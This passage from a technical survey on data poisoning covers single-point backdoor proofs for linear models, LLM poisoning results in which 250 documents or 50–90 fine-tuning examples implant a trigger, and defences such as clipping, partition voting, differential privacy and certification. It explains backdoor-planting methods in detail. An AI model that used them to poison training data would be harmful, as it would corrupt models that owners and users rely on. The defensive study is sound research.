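$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max(0,\, 1 - y_i\, w\cdot x_i)$$

This is the hinge loss with a penalty on large weights, and $C$ sets how much the data count relative to the penalty. There are $n$ clean examples, each of length at most $R$. The attacker draws a random unit vector $u$ and submits the point $x_p = r u$ with a positive label. The next step is to prove that a large enough $r$ forces the model to fit this point, whatever the clean data are.

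At the minimum the slope is zero, which means

$$w = C\sum_i a_i\, y_i\, x_i$$

This is the weighted sum of training points from the SVM attack, with $a_i$ scaled so that an example short of the margin has the maximum, 1. Suppose the trained model has not fitted the poisoned point, so that its score is below 1. Then its own $a$ is 1. Taking the inner product of both sides with $x_p$ gives

$$w\cdot x_p \;\ge\; C r^2 - C n \tau R r$$

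where $\tau$ is the largest cosine, in absolute value, between $x_p$ and any clean example. The first term is the poisoned point's own contribution, and the second is the most that $n$ clean examples could subtract. The poisoned point's length counts twice in the first term, because a longer point moves the weights further and its score also responds more to the move. So for large $r$ the right-hand side exceeds 1, which contradicts the assumption. This happens when

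$$r > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + 4/C}\right)$$

If the model's scores on clean inputs always lie between $-B$ and $B$, the attacker can then use $B x_p$ as the trigger. Adding it to a clean input makes the score at least $-B + B \cdot 1 = 0$, which counts as positive, so every input with the trigger gets the attacker's label.

The attacker can choose a random direction without seeing the clean data, because in many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost everything. In 784 dimensions, its cosine with a given picture is typically about 0.04. But the attacker has to allow for the picture in the set that is least perpendicular to the direction. For a 99% chance of success against 1,000 clean pictures, $\tau$ has to be about 0.16. With $C = 1$ and inputs scaled so that $R = 1$, the formula then gives a poisoned point about 160 times as long as the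 longest clean picture. For the 60,000 pictures in MNIST, the poisoned point has to be about 11,000 times as long.

The attack still uses only one poisoned point as the dataset grows, but the length that guarantees success grows slightly faster than the dataset. Such a point influences the weights more like thousands of ordinary examples than like one.

This changes if the attacker knows a direction along which the clean data have no component. In many sets of digit pictures, for instance, some corner pixels are always black. For such a direction, $\tau$ is zero and the condition becomes $r > 1/\sqrt{C}$, however large the dataset.

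Clean predictions also don't change in this case. The weights split into a part along $u$ and a part perpendicular to it. Clean scores depend only on the perpendicular part, and the poisoned point's score depends only on the part along $u$. The penalty $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the sum of the two parts' squared lengths, so training solves two separate problems, and the clean one has the same solution as it would without the poisoned point. Peinemann and colleagues checked this by adding a column of zeros to their clean data and using it for the attack. On 100 random test examples, the poisoned and clean models gave identical predictions to two decimal places.

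If clean data do use the direction, only a general bound applies. The poisoned model's error on clean data is at most $1/(1 - 1/n)$ times its error on the mixed data, or 1.001 times for $n = 1{,}000$. Both errors are measured relative to the best possible predictor. If training on the mixed data gives a poor model, that model can be just as poor on clean data and still satisfy the bound.

### Regression

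The proof for linear regression is similar, but the squared error makes the attack harder. The poisoned point's pull fades as the prediction approaches the false label $B$, so the model never quite reaches it, and the attacker has to accept some shortfall $\varphi$. In an unused direction, the required length is

$$r > \frac{\sqrt{\varphi(B-\varphi)}}{\varphi\sqrt{C}}$$

With $B = C = 1$, a shortfall of 0.1 requires a length of 3, and a shortfall of 0.01 requires about 10. If clean data use the direction, the bound again has a term that grows with $n\tau R$, and that term is larger than in classification because a clean prediction can be off by as much as $2B$.

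The attacker also has to produce a particular number, not just a positive score. The trigger's strength must be $(B - w\cdot x)/(w\cdot x_p)$, so the proof assumes the attacker can query the poisoned model for the predictions $w\cdot x$ and $w\cdot x_p$. When Peinemann and colleagues replaced these predictions with known labels, the attack was less accurate but still worked reasonably well if the model's test error was small.

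### An attacker who knows all the data

An earlier result gives a single poisoned point much more power, but it assumes the attacker knows every clean example. Peinemann and colleagues attribute it to Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*. The attacker picks the weights they want the owner's training to reach, computes the total clean gradient $G$ at those weights, and submits a point whose gradient there is $-G$, which makes the total zero. The losses of linear and logistic regression have no other low points where training could get stuck, so it ends at the attacker's weights.

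In linear regression the point is easy to find. If $G = (3, -4)$, the attacker submits $x_p = (-3, 4)$ with a label 1 below the desired model's prediction. The error is 1, so the point's gradient is $(-3, 4)$.

This attacker controls the whole model, whereas the one in Peinemann and colleagues' work gets only a trigger. For linear regression, the attacker needs slightly less than full knowledge, since $G$ depends only on certain totals over the dataset, but an outsider is unlikely to have those either. In logistic regression, the gap can't exceed 1, so the poisoned point has to be longer than $G$. If the owner limits the length of inputs, the attacker faces the same obstacle as with a single flipped label and can barely move the weights on a large dataset.

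Hoang also considers owners who defend by clipping gradients or taking their geometric median. The main theorem covers a model with $D$ weights, $H$ honest examples and $P$ poisoned ones. If the clean inputs have no preferred direction, the attacker can still impose any weights once $P/H$ is at least $13/\sqrt{D}$, which is 1.3% for a million weights. But the theorem also requires $H$ to be more than $6{,}272\, D \ln D$, and the two conditions can't both hold when there is only one poisoned example.

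### Do the premises hold in practice?

In experiments, the attack worked much better than the worst-case formula suggests. Peinemann and colleagues used five classification and two regression datasets, including 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures sorted into vehicles and animals, and averaged their results over ten random splits. With one poisoned point, the classifiers assigned every test input with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class. Accuracy on clean data fell modestly, if at all.

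On spam emails, CIFAR-10 and one of the regression datasets, the poisoned point was no longer than the longest clean example. The formula assumes that every clean example has the largest possible gradient and the worst possible angle to the poisoned point. In practice, many clean examples lie beyond the margin, where their gradient is zero, and the gradients of others cancel out.

The trigger is a bigger problem for the attacker. On CIFAR-10, it was about four times as long as the longest clean picture, so its pixel values would probably exceed the range an image file can store. An owner who clips pixel values would remove most of such a trigger.

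Clipping isn't a complete protection, however. Suppose a linear classifier has $C = 1$ and 100 corner pixels are always black in clean pictures. If the attacker sets all of them to full brightness in the poisoned picture, the model gives that picture a score of 1, and a trigger of the same brightness adds only 1 to any score. A fainter poisoned picture works better. At a tenth of full brightness, its length is 1, just enough to reach a score of 1 after training. The attacker can then use a trigger ten times as bright, which adds 10 to the score and stays within the permitted range.

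Rescaling every input to the same length would limit the poisoned point's influence during training, but it would not stop the trigger from working afterwards, at least in a linear classifier without a bias. Multiplying an input by a positive number can't change the sign of its score, so a rescaled input with the trigger still gets the attacker's label.

The revised proof covers deep networks that have no biases and use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The layers must be very wide, and the weights must stay close to their random starting values during training. The attacker also needs a bound on how quickly the network's output changes near the poisoned point.

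Without biases, scaling an input scales the output $f$ by the same factor, so for a trigger of strength $\alpha$

$$f(x + \alpha x_p) = \alpha\, f(x_p + x/\alpha)$$

For large $\alpha$, the input is mostly the poisoned point, with only a faint trace of $x$. The network has learned to give the poisoned point a positive score, so it gives this input one too. The trigger therefore works by largely replacing the original picture, which makes it far more conspicuous than a sticker on a road sign.

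Common image networks have biases and learn their features during training, so the proof doesn't apply to them. The experiments are some evidence that the conditions are stricter than necessary, because ReLU networks with three to five hidden layers also gave the attacker's answer on every triggered input. By contrast, Shafahi and colleagues added a single image that had to look normal, and their attack worked only while the earlier layers stayed frozen. Peinemann and colleagues didn't study whether an owner would notice the poisoned point.

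### How many documents for a large language model?

For large language models, the best evidence concerns hundreds of poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and most grew in proportion to the model. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

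Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the trained model wrote gibberish after the trigger and sensible text otherwise. The measure was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 meant noticeably broken text.

The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The required share therefore fell by a factor of more than 20, while the number of documents needed hardly changed.

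This may be because a document's weight within its batch doesn't depend on how many other batches there are, as in the dilution arithmetic. Clean text also never contains the trigger phrase, so training on it should do little to undo what the model learns about the phrase. The phrase is much like the unused direction in the linear proof.

The number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant, but it is well above one. Even 100 documents were too few, and the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total. In a separate experiment on an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, the attack needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained a higher density of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. Language models are usually trained on most documents only once or a few times, so a single poisoned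 document would provide very few steps.

Poisoning a model during fine-tuning takes fewer examples. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. They fitted a formula to their fine-tuning results in which the required number grows roughly as $\log\log n$. Taken literally, that is an increase of about a quarter over this range.

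The learning rate mattered far more than the amount of clean data. Raising it 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. If only the total size of the poisoned steps counted, about six examples would have been enough at the higher rate, so the number of steps probably matters too.

Backdoors can also fade. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the German responses slowly became rarer. Training the model to answer German questions in English worked much faster, and 100 such examples brought the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%. Unlike ordinary clean text, these examples oppose the behaviour the attacker wanted.

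A different attack targets language models that search a collection of documents before answering. The attacker plants a passage in that collection, and Peinemann and colleagues cite success rates of 28% to 100% for attacks with a single passage. These attacks poison the collection rather than the training data, so we can learn little from them about the effect of training on one document.

### Two theories from 2026

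The theory of linear models predicts that an attack is harder when only a small share of the data is poisoned. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analysed a model simple enough to solve exactly, a single unit whose output can include the square of a feature. The attacker shifts a fraction $\pi$ of the examples in one class by a trigger of strength $\alpha$ and relabels them.

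If the unit is purely linear, training gives it a weight in the trigger's direction proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A triggered input is displaced by $\alpha$, so its score changes by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. If the unit can also learn a squared feature aligned with the trigger, that feature gets a weight proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$ and responds to the trigger with $\alpha^2$, for a total proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$. To keep the effect constant as $\pi$ shrinks, the attacker needs

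$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2} \;\text{(linear)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4} \;\text{(with feature learning)}$$

For one poisoned example, $\pi$ is proportional to $1/n$. If the dataset grows from a thousand examples to a million, the trigger must be about 32 times stronger for the linear model but only 5.6 times stronger for the model that learns its feature. This is an extrapolation, because the theory assumes unlimited data and the simulations did not test poison shares below 1%. At a 1% share, on data generated to match the statistics of MNIST digits, the same trigger succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% of the time without it.

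Seddik and Seddik offer this as a mechanism for the near-constant number of documents, but I think it is only part of the explanation. In the pretraining experiments, the poison share fell 22-fold between the smallest and largest standard runs. Under the theory, the trigger would need to be about 2.2 times stronger to compensate, but the attackers used the same kind of trigger throughout.

The theory supports the search for unused directions, because under its formulas the required trigger is weakest in directions where clean data vary least. Seddik and Seddik write at one point that high-variance directions need a weaker trigger, but this contradicts their definition of trigger strength.

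One poisoned document is much less useful to an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studies how a model's performance on clean text declines as the poisoned share $\varepsilon$ rises. In a smooth model, a small share shifts the weights by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. If one document in a million is poisoned, $\varepsilon^2$ is $10^{-12}$. The loss on a single test input is generally not flat at that minimum, so it can change in proportion to $\varepsilon$ itself, which is one reason targeted attacks require less poison.

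In the language models that Halder and colleagues trained, perplexity rose with a fractional power of $\varepsilon$ rather than following the square law, and the power depended on the model's size and the length of training. They show that rare, extreme examples in the data can produce such laws. In their simplified model, the exponent can be 0.6 or 1.33 for the same distribution of data, depending on whether the number of dimensions grows as fast as the number of examples. A smaller exponent means that a tiny share of poison does relatively more harm. However, they used larger poison shares than backdoor studies do, so we can't infer much about a single document from their fitted curves.

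### What one new text does to a language model

The most direct evidence about the effect of a single text comes from Google DeepMind and doesn't involve an attacker. For *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), Sun, Aksitov and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,320 short texts, then trained models on them one at a time. One text claimed that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also gave "vermilion" as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

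They call this priming and measure it by how much the keyword's probability rises in other contexts on the same theme. The effect was much weaker in contexts on a different theme, such as jobs instead of colours.

In the main experiments, the new text replaced one of the eight examples in each batch for 20 to 40 consecutive batches. This small amount of text therefore made up an eighth of the training examples, which resembles the attack that places one point in every batch. Sun and colleagues also tried showing the text only once every 20 batches, and three appearances were enough to produce the same pattern of priming. The text was then about one in 160 training examples, still a much higher share than any single document has in pretraining.

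The strength of the priming was partly predictable from the probability that the model, before training, gave to the keyword at its place in the text. When that probability was below about one in a thousand, the text usually caused priming, and above that it caused very little. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models.

The size of a single step can't explain the threshold under the first-order rule. A surprising word has a large gap, but the gap is already 0.9 for a keyword with a probability of 0.1 and can hardly grow from there. Sun and colleagues considered whether the total amount of learning might explain the difference, since the model has more to learn before it memorises a very unlikely word. Priming grew along with memorisation over the first five steps in PaLM 2 but not in Gemma or Llama, and the researchers say they still don't understand the mechanism.

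They did get good evidence that surprise causes priming and doesn't just predict it. They took the 48 texts that caused the most priming and added intermediate explanations to make the keyword less surprising. Priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in the other two models, while the models still learned the original text.

In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues discarded the largest 8% of the weight changes. PaLM 2 still memorized the text, but priming, a side effect of learning it, fell by a median of 96%.

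## Detecting a poisoned point and limiting its effect

Sun and colleagues discarded the largest weight changes, a defence that doesn't require the owner to judge whether a text is harmful. Yang and colleagues instead proposed a defence meant to detect bad examples as they arrive.

### Counting high losses

Yang and colleagues base their detector on the loss of each incoming example:

1. Run the example through the network and compute its loss for the label that came with it.
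2. If the loss exceeds a threshold, record a warning.
3. If the number of warnings exceeds a second threshold, measure the network's accuracy on a validation set.
4. Raise the alarm if the accuracy is abnormal. Otherwise, reset the count to zero.

Training computes the loss anyway, so the detector adds very little computation until it has to check accuracy. On MNIST, Yang and colleagues found that the smallest loss from a poisoned example was larger than the largest loss from a normal one, even when the poisoned inputs were random noise. They plot this gap for randomly selected inputs but don't give a value for either threshold.

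The gap would probably disappear in a larger sample. Their network misclassified about 3% of digits, and any model will give a low probability to the true class of some correctly labelled digits. If that probability is 0.001, the loss is 6.9, the same as for the 5 labelled 6 in the earlier example. A high loss can therefore come from a model error rather than a wrong label.

If one correct example in a thousand exceeds the threshold, an owner who screens 60,000 pictures gets about 60 false warnings for one real one. Discarding every example with a high loss would also remove rare examples that the model most needs to learn from. In Koh and Liang's hospital data, for instance, the model could learn about children from only four patients.

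The warning count causes the opposite problem. Suppose the owner checks accuracy only after more than five warnings. A single poisoned point causes one warning. If the point changes only the prediction for one target input, later examples look normal and the count stays at one. If other warnings eventually trigger the check, accuracy will look fine and the detector will reset the count.

If the point ruins the whole network, the detector does detect the damage, but late. If accuracy fell to 8.84%, as in Yang and colleagues' attack, the network would misclassify about nine in ten of the following examples, so the sixth warning would come after about six more examples. Computing the loss before the update and holding back any suspicious example for review would be safer.

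Some clean-label images would also trigger a warning. In the feature-collision attack, the poisoned image of a dog has the features of a fish, so the network's loss on the label "dog" is high.

### Filters that look for unusual inputs

Other filters examine the input. A limit on the length of inputs would stop the very large points in Peinemann and colleagues' worst-case formula. An owner could also reject any input with a non-zero value in a feature that has always been zero, which would block points that use the most convenient unused directions.

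Poison that looks ordinary passes such tests. Geiping and colleagues found that their altered pictures were distributed like clean ones, so filters did almost no better than random guessing.

Current filters do much better against large attacks. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, screen captioned pictures before training. They reason that a small set of poisoned examples can succeed only if the examples reinforce one another, such as by repeating a phrase across unrelated pictures. Their filter ranks every example on six features, including how often a piece of its text recurs and whether similar pictures have similar captions, and removes those that rank near the top on several features. Across 19 attack configurations, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones.

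When only one point is poisoned, there are no other poisoned points for it to resemble. It might still stand out because its caption doesn't match its picture, but so do many unusual but harmless examples, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that rare benign examples can get extreme values. Their filter also failed against some attackers who knew how it worked, and it removed data from collections that contained no poison.

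### Limiting the damage

The remaining defences don't need to identify the poisoned point. Each limits a different factor in the attack, and some work much better against one of the attacker's aims than another.

| Defence | What it limits | Accuracy collapses | Predictions shift to a chosen class | One prediction changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping or a low learning rate | size of each step | reduces the harm | reduces the harm | reduces the harm, less so over many steps |
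| Mixing new data with old | the point's share of each step | reduces the harm | reduces the harm | helps if the old data resemble the point |
| Testing before release | which updates go live | catches it | catches it if the test counts predictions by class | usually misses it |
| Keeping the previous model | how long the harm lasts | undoes it | undoes it | undoes it once someone notices |

Gradient clipping sets a maximum length $C$ for each example's gradient $g$ and shortens any that exceed it:

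$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)$$

In a trained model, clipping each example's gradient to a maximum length $C$ mostly affects examples with a large gap between prediction and label. Suppose a batch holds 99 clean examples with gradients of length 0.05 and one poisoned example with a gradient of length 5. Without clipping, the poisoned gradient is about as long as all the clean ones combined. With $C = 0.1$, it is 2% as long. A lower learning rate would have shrunk all 100 gradients equally. The owner has to clip each example's gradient separately, because clipping only the batch average would leave the poisoned point's share of it unchanged.

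Clipping the gradient slows a single-point attack but doesn't stop it. In the logistic example with a learning rate of 1, the score of $(0.5, 1)$ after the first step is 0.894 with clipping at $C = 0.1$ and −0.321 without it. With clipping, the score still drops below zero at the tenth step.

*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* directly tests the effect of one poisoned example. The researchers trained models on clean data, then retrained them for 50 epochs on the same data plus one feature-collision point. They prepared up to 100 candidate points for each of 100 targets and counted the attack as successful if any candidate worked, so the success rates are higher than a single attempt would achieve.

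On a dataset of shopping records, clipping gradients cut the attack's success rate against a linear model from 46.58% to 9.33%. On CIFAR-10, it cut the rate against a convolutional network from 50% to 21%, but the network lost nearly half its accuracy. Adding random noise to the clipped gradients kept the success rate about the same and reduced the loss of accuracy to about 15%.

Clipping limits the effect of each point, so it helped much less when the attacker could add more of them. In attacks on the linear model, the strictest clipping raised the average number of points needed from 1.08 to 5.43, but the attack still succeeded on more than 94% of targets.

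Mixing each new example with 99 old ones dilutes a poisoned point, as described in the previous section. The old examples should come from a trusted store. If new examples go into the store automatically, the poisoned point does too, and the model trains on it repeatedly.

The owner can also train a copy of the model, test it, and release it only if it passes. This would have stopped every attack in which accuracy collapsed. To catch a shift towards a chosen class, the owner should count how often the model predicts each class, since a jump from 10% to 60% for "deer" would be obvious.

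Neither test would reveal a single changed prediction. An older defence called RONI trains with and without a new example and rejects the example if it lowers accuracy. It would also miss such a change, and targeted attacks have defeated it. Comparing the old and new models' predictions on recent inputs could reveal the change only if the target were among those inputs. A targeted loan application, for instance, might not arrive until after the update.

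If the owner keeps the previous weights and a log of what went into each update, they can undo an attack in minutes. In the sole-point setting, they can also use the log to find the poisoned example, because only one example went into the update. They must delete that example before retraining, or the model will learn it again. But someone has to notice the attack before the owner can roll it back, and an attack aimed at one luggage scan may already have succeeded by then.

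### A vote that one point cannot swing

None of these defences guarantees that a prediction will stay the same. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains such a guarantee by splitting the training data into separate parts, training one model on each, and combining their predictions by vote. An added point lands in only one part, so it can change only one vote.

Suppose 50 models vote on a picture, 30 for "dog" and 20 for "fish". In the worst case, one poisoned point turns a dog vote into a fish vote, and the result is 29 to 21. Four points make it 26 to 24, and five make it 25 to 25. Levine and Feizi number the classes and give ties to the lower number. For a winning class $c$ with $n_c$ votes, the number of added or deleted points that certainly can't change the result is

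$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c'\neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if the rival class has the lower number and 0 otherwise. Here that gives five points if "dog" has the lower number and four if "fish" does. An altered picture counts as two changes, one deletion and one insertion, because the new version may land in a different part. The 30 to 20 vote can therefore withstand two altered pictures.

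The guarantee holds regardless of the point's content, its label or how much the attacker knows. One added point can change the result only if the winner leads by two votes or fewer. The method must assign each example to a part based only on the example itself, so that adding a point doesn't reshuffle the others (Levine and Feizi use the sum of its pixel values). Each model's training must also be fully repeatable, including its random seed.

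Accuracy falls because each model sees only a fraction of the data. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test pictures are still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
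| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |

With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the vote is wrong on more than half of the pictures even without an attack. An owner who worries about only one poisoned point needs just three models to protect every picture on which they all agree, since that point can at most change the vote from 3–0 to 2–1.

If the attacker can change only labels, every model can learn its features from all the pictures without using their labels. On CIFAR-10, a vote of 50 models trained this way reaches 90.89% accuracy, and its predictions for half of the test pictures withstand 25 flipped labels.

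Levine and Feizi assume that one poisoned point always controls the vote of the model trained on it. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* replaces this assumption with a calculation of how many flipped labels each model can withstand. In one CIFAR-10 setup, the guarantee covered a median of 219 flips with 10 models and 173 with 1,000. Splitting the data among so many models may therefore be unnecessary, at least against label flips.

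Small datasets are harder to protect. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies voting to models that classify items by the links between them. When an attacker could tamper with both labels and links, the smaller datasets could be split into only about ten parts, and hardly any predictions had a usable guarantee against even one poisoned label or link.

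Voting can also help where the guarantee no longer applies. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tests an attack that manipulates 10% of the preference data for a small language model, OLMo-1B, to promote particular names. For "Starbucks", the attack succeeded 24.3% of the time against a single model and 1.56% of the time against 20 models voting on each token. With that much poison, every model had probably trained on some of it.

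### What differential privacy bounds

Differential privacy was developed to stop a trained model from revealing whether a particular person's record was in its training data. To do that, it has to limit how much any one record can affect the model, which also limits a poisoned one. A random training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set $S$ of possible models,

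$$P[M(D') \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D) \in S] + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is tiny. Let $S$ be all the models that read a particular 5 as a 6. If training on clean data produces such a model in 1% of runs, one poisoned point can raise that to at most 2.7% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and about 20% at $\varepsilon = 3$. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the definition permits more than 99.9%, so it gives essentially no protection.

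Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, apply this to an attacker who wants to make the average of some quantity small, such as the distance between the trained model and one the attacker has chosen. With $\delta = 0$, changing $k$ examples can't shrink that average by more than a factor of $e^{k\varepsilon}$. To cut it to a tenth, an attacker needs to change at least 3 examples at $\varepsilon = 1$ and at least 24 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. In experiments, their attacks reduced it by less than the bound allows, so the protection may be stronger than the theory guarantees.

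The usual method clips every example's gradient and adds random noise to each step, and the noise makes the model less accurate. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained to grade eye disease from photographs of the retina. Its score, for which guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%, fell from 83.6% without privacy to 79.2% at $\varepsilon = 3$ and 69.3% at $\varepsilon = 1$. A similar network reached 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 1$, probably because CIFAR-10 resembles ImageNet much more than retinal photographs do. The privacy guarantee doesn't cover the pretraining data, so it doesn't limit the effect of a poisoned point there.

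It also matters which part of an example the method protects. Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, reached 82.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 1$ without pretraining, well ahead of earlier methods. But their method treats the labels as public and protects only the inputs, so its guarantee doesn't cover a flipped label.

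Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, trained a one-billion-parameter language model entirely under differential privacy, at $\varepsilon \le 2$. They say it is about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it scored 51.78%, compared with 71.34% for Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size.

The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one document. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments averaged about 1,700 tokens, and a document of that length would span at least two sequences. For two sequences, the factor rises from $e^2$ (about 7) to $e^4$ (about 55). Some documents also appeared up to seven times in the training data, and each copy counts separately.

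The clipping experiments suggest that weaker privacy can still be useful even without a meaningful guarantee. But against an attack with many altered pictures, Geiping and colleagues could reduce the success rate to below 15% only by losing over 20% in validation accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Exact certificates

Voting and differential privacy both change how the owner trains the model. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) leave training unchanged and compute the most damage any permitted attack could do. They write the attack and the training as one optimisation problem. A yes-or-no variable for each example records whether the attacker has changed it, a set of equations represents each gradient step, and the objective is the number of errors on the test set. A solver then searches for stronger attacks while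 lowering an upper limit on the damage an attack could do. The result is exact when the strongest attack found reaches that limit.

So far this works only on tiny problems, using models with a single linear layer and training sets of 80 to 320 examples. On 100 points in two interlocking half-moons, the solver could prove its answer within an hour only when fewer than six labels were flipped. With more flips, it gave a valid but looser limit. The certificates also assume a fixed random seed and order of examples, so a different seed needs a new certificate.

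The owner of such a small dataset could try every possible flip of a single label. A point with an arbitrary input is much harder to certify because there are infinitely many candidates.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* scales to all of MNIST and CIFAR-10, but only for label flips and only for networks so wide that they behave like a fixed similarity measure. With two classes and strong enough regularisation, such a network classifies an input $t$ by the sign of

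$$\sum_i y_i\, Q(t, x_i)$$

where $Q$ is the similarity and each label $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Flipping one label reverses the sign of its term, so the sum changes by twice that term. One flip can therefore change the prediction only if a single training example contributes more than half of the total. With thousands of similar training pictures, that should be very rare. The certificate is exact only for infinitely wide networks, although the error shrinks as the network gets wider.

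### Randomised learners

Learning theory gives a broader answer about what any defence could achieve. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, the attacker sees the training data and the test example, then changes up to a fraction $\eta$ of the data to cause an error on that example. No model in the owner's chosen family has to fit the clean data perfectly. The best achievable error, beyond that of the best model in the family, is about

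$$\sqrt{d\,\eta}$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the family can fit.

Only learners that use randomness can achieve this, because an attacker can force any deterministic learner to an error close to 1 by changing a small share of the data, on the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ examples. For example, suppose a learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and predicts whichever side came up more often. The number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, so an attacker who knows the next toss and can change 100 records can almost always tip the majority the wrong way, raising the error from 50% to about 98%. A learner that predicts heads with a probability that rises gradually with the share of heads has no such tipping point. The learner in the proof similarly chooses a model at random, favouring those with low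 training loss, a technique from differential privacy.

A suitably designed learner keeps this protection even if the attacker sees its random choices before poisoning the data. The theorem requires randomness that makes the predictions change gradually with the data. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, so the theorem doesn't show that random starting weights protect an ordinary network.

For a single poisoned point, $\eta = 1/n$ and the formula gives $\sqrt{d/n}$, which is also the usual rate of error from learning on a limited sample with no attacker. In the coin example, changing one record raises even the deterministic learner's error only slightly, from 50% to about 50.8%, because a single record matters only when the tosses are almost exactly tied.
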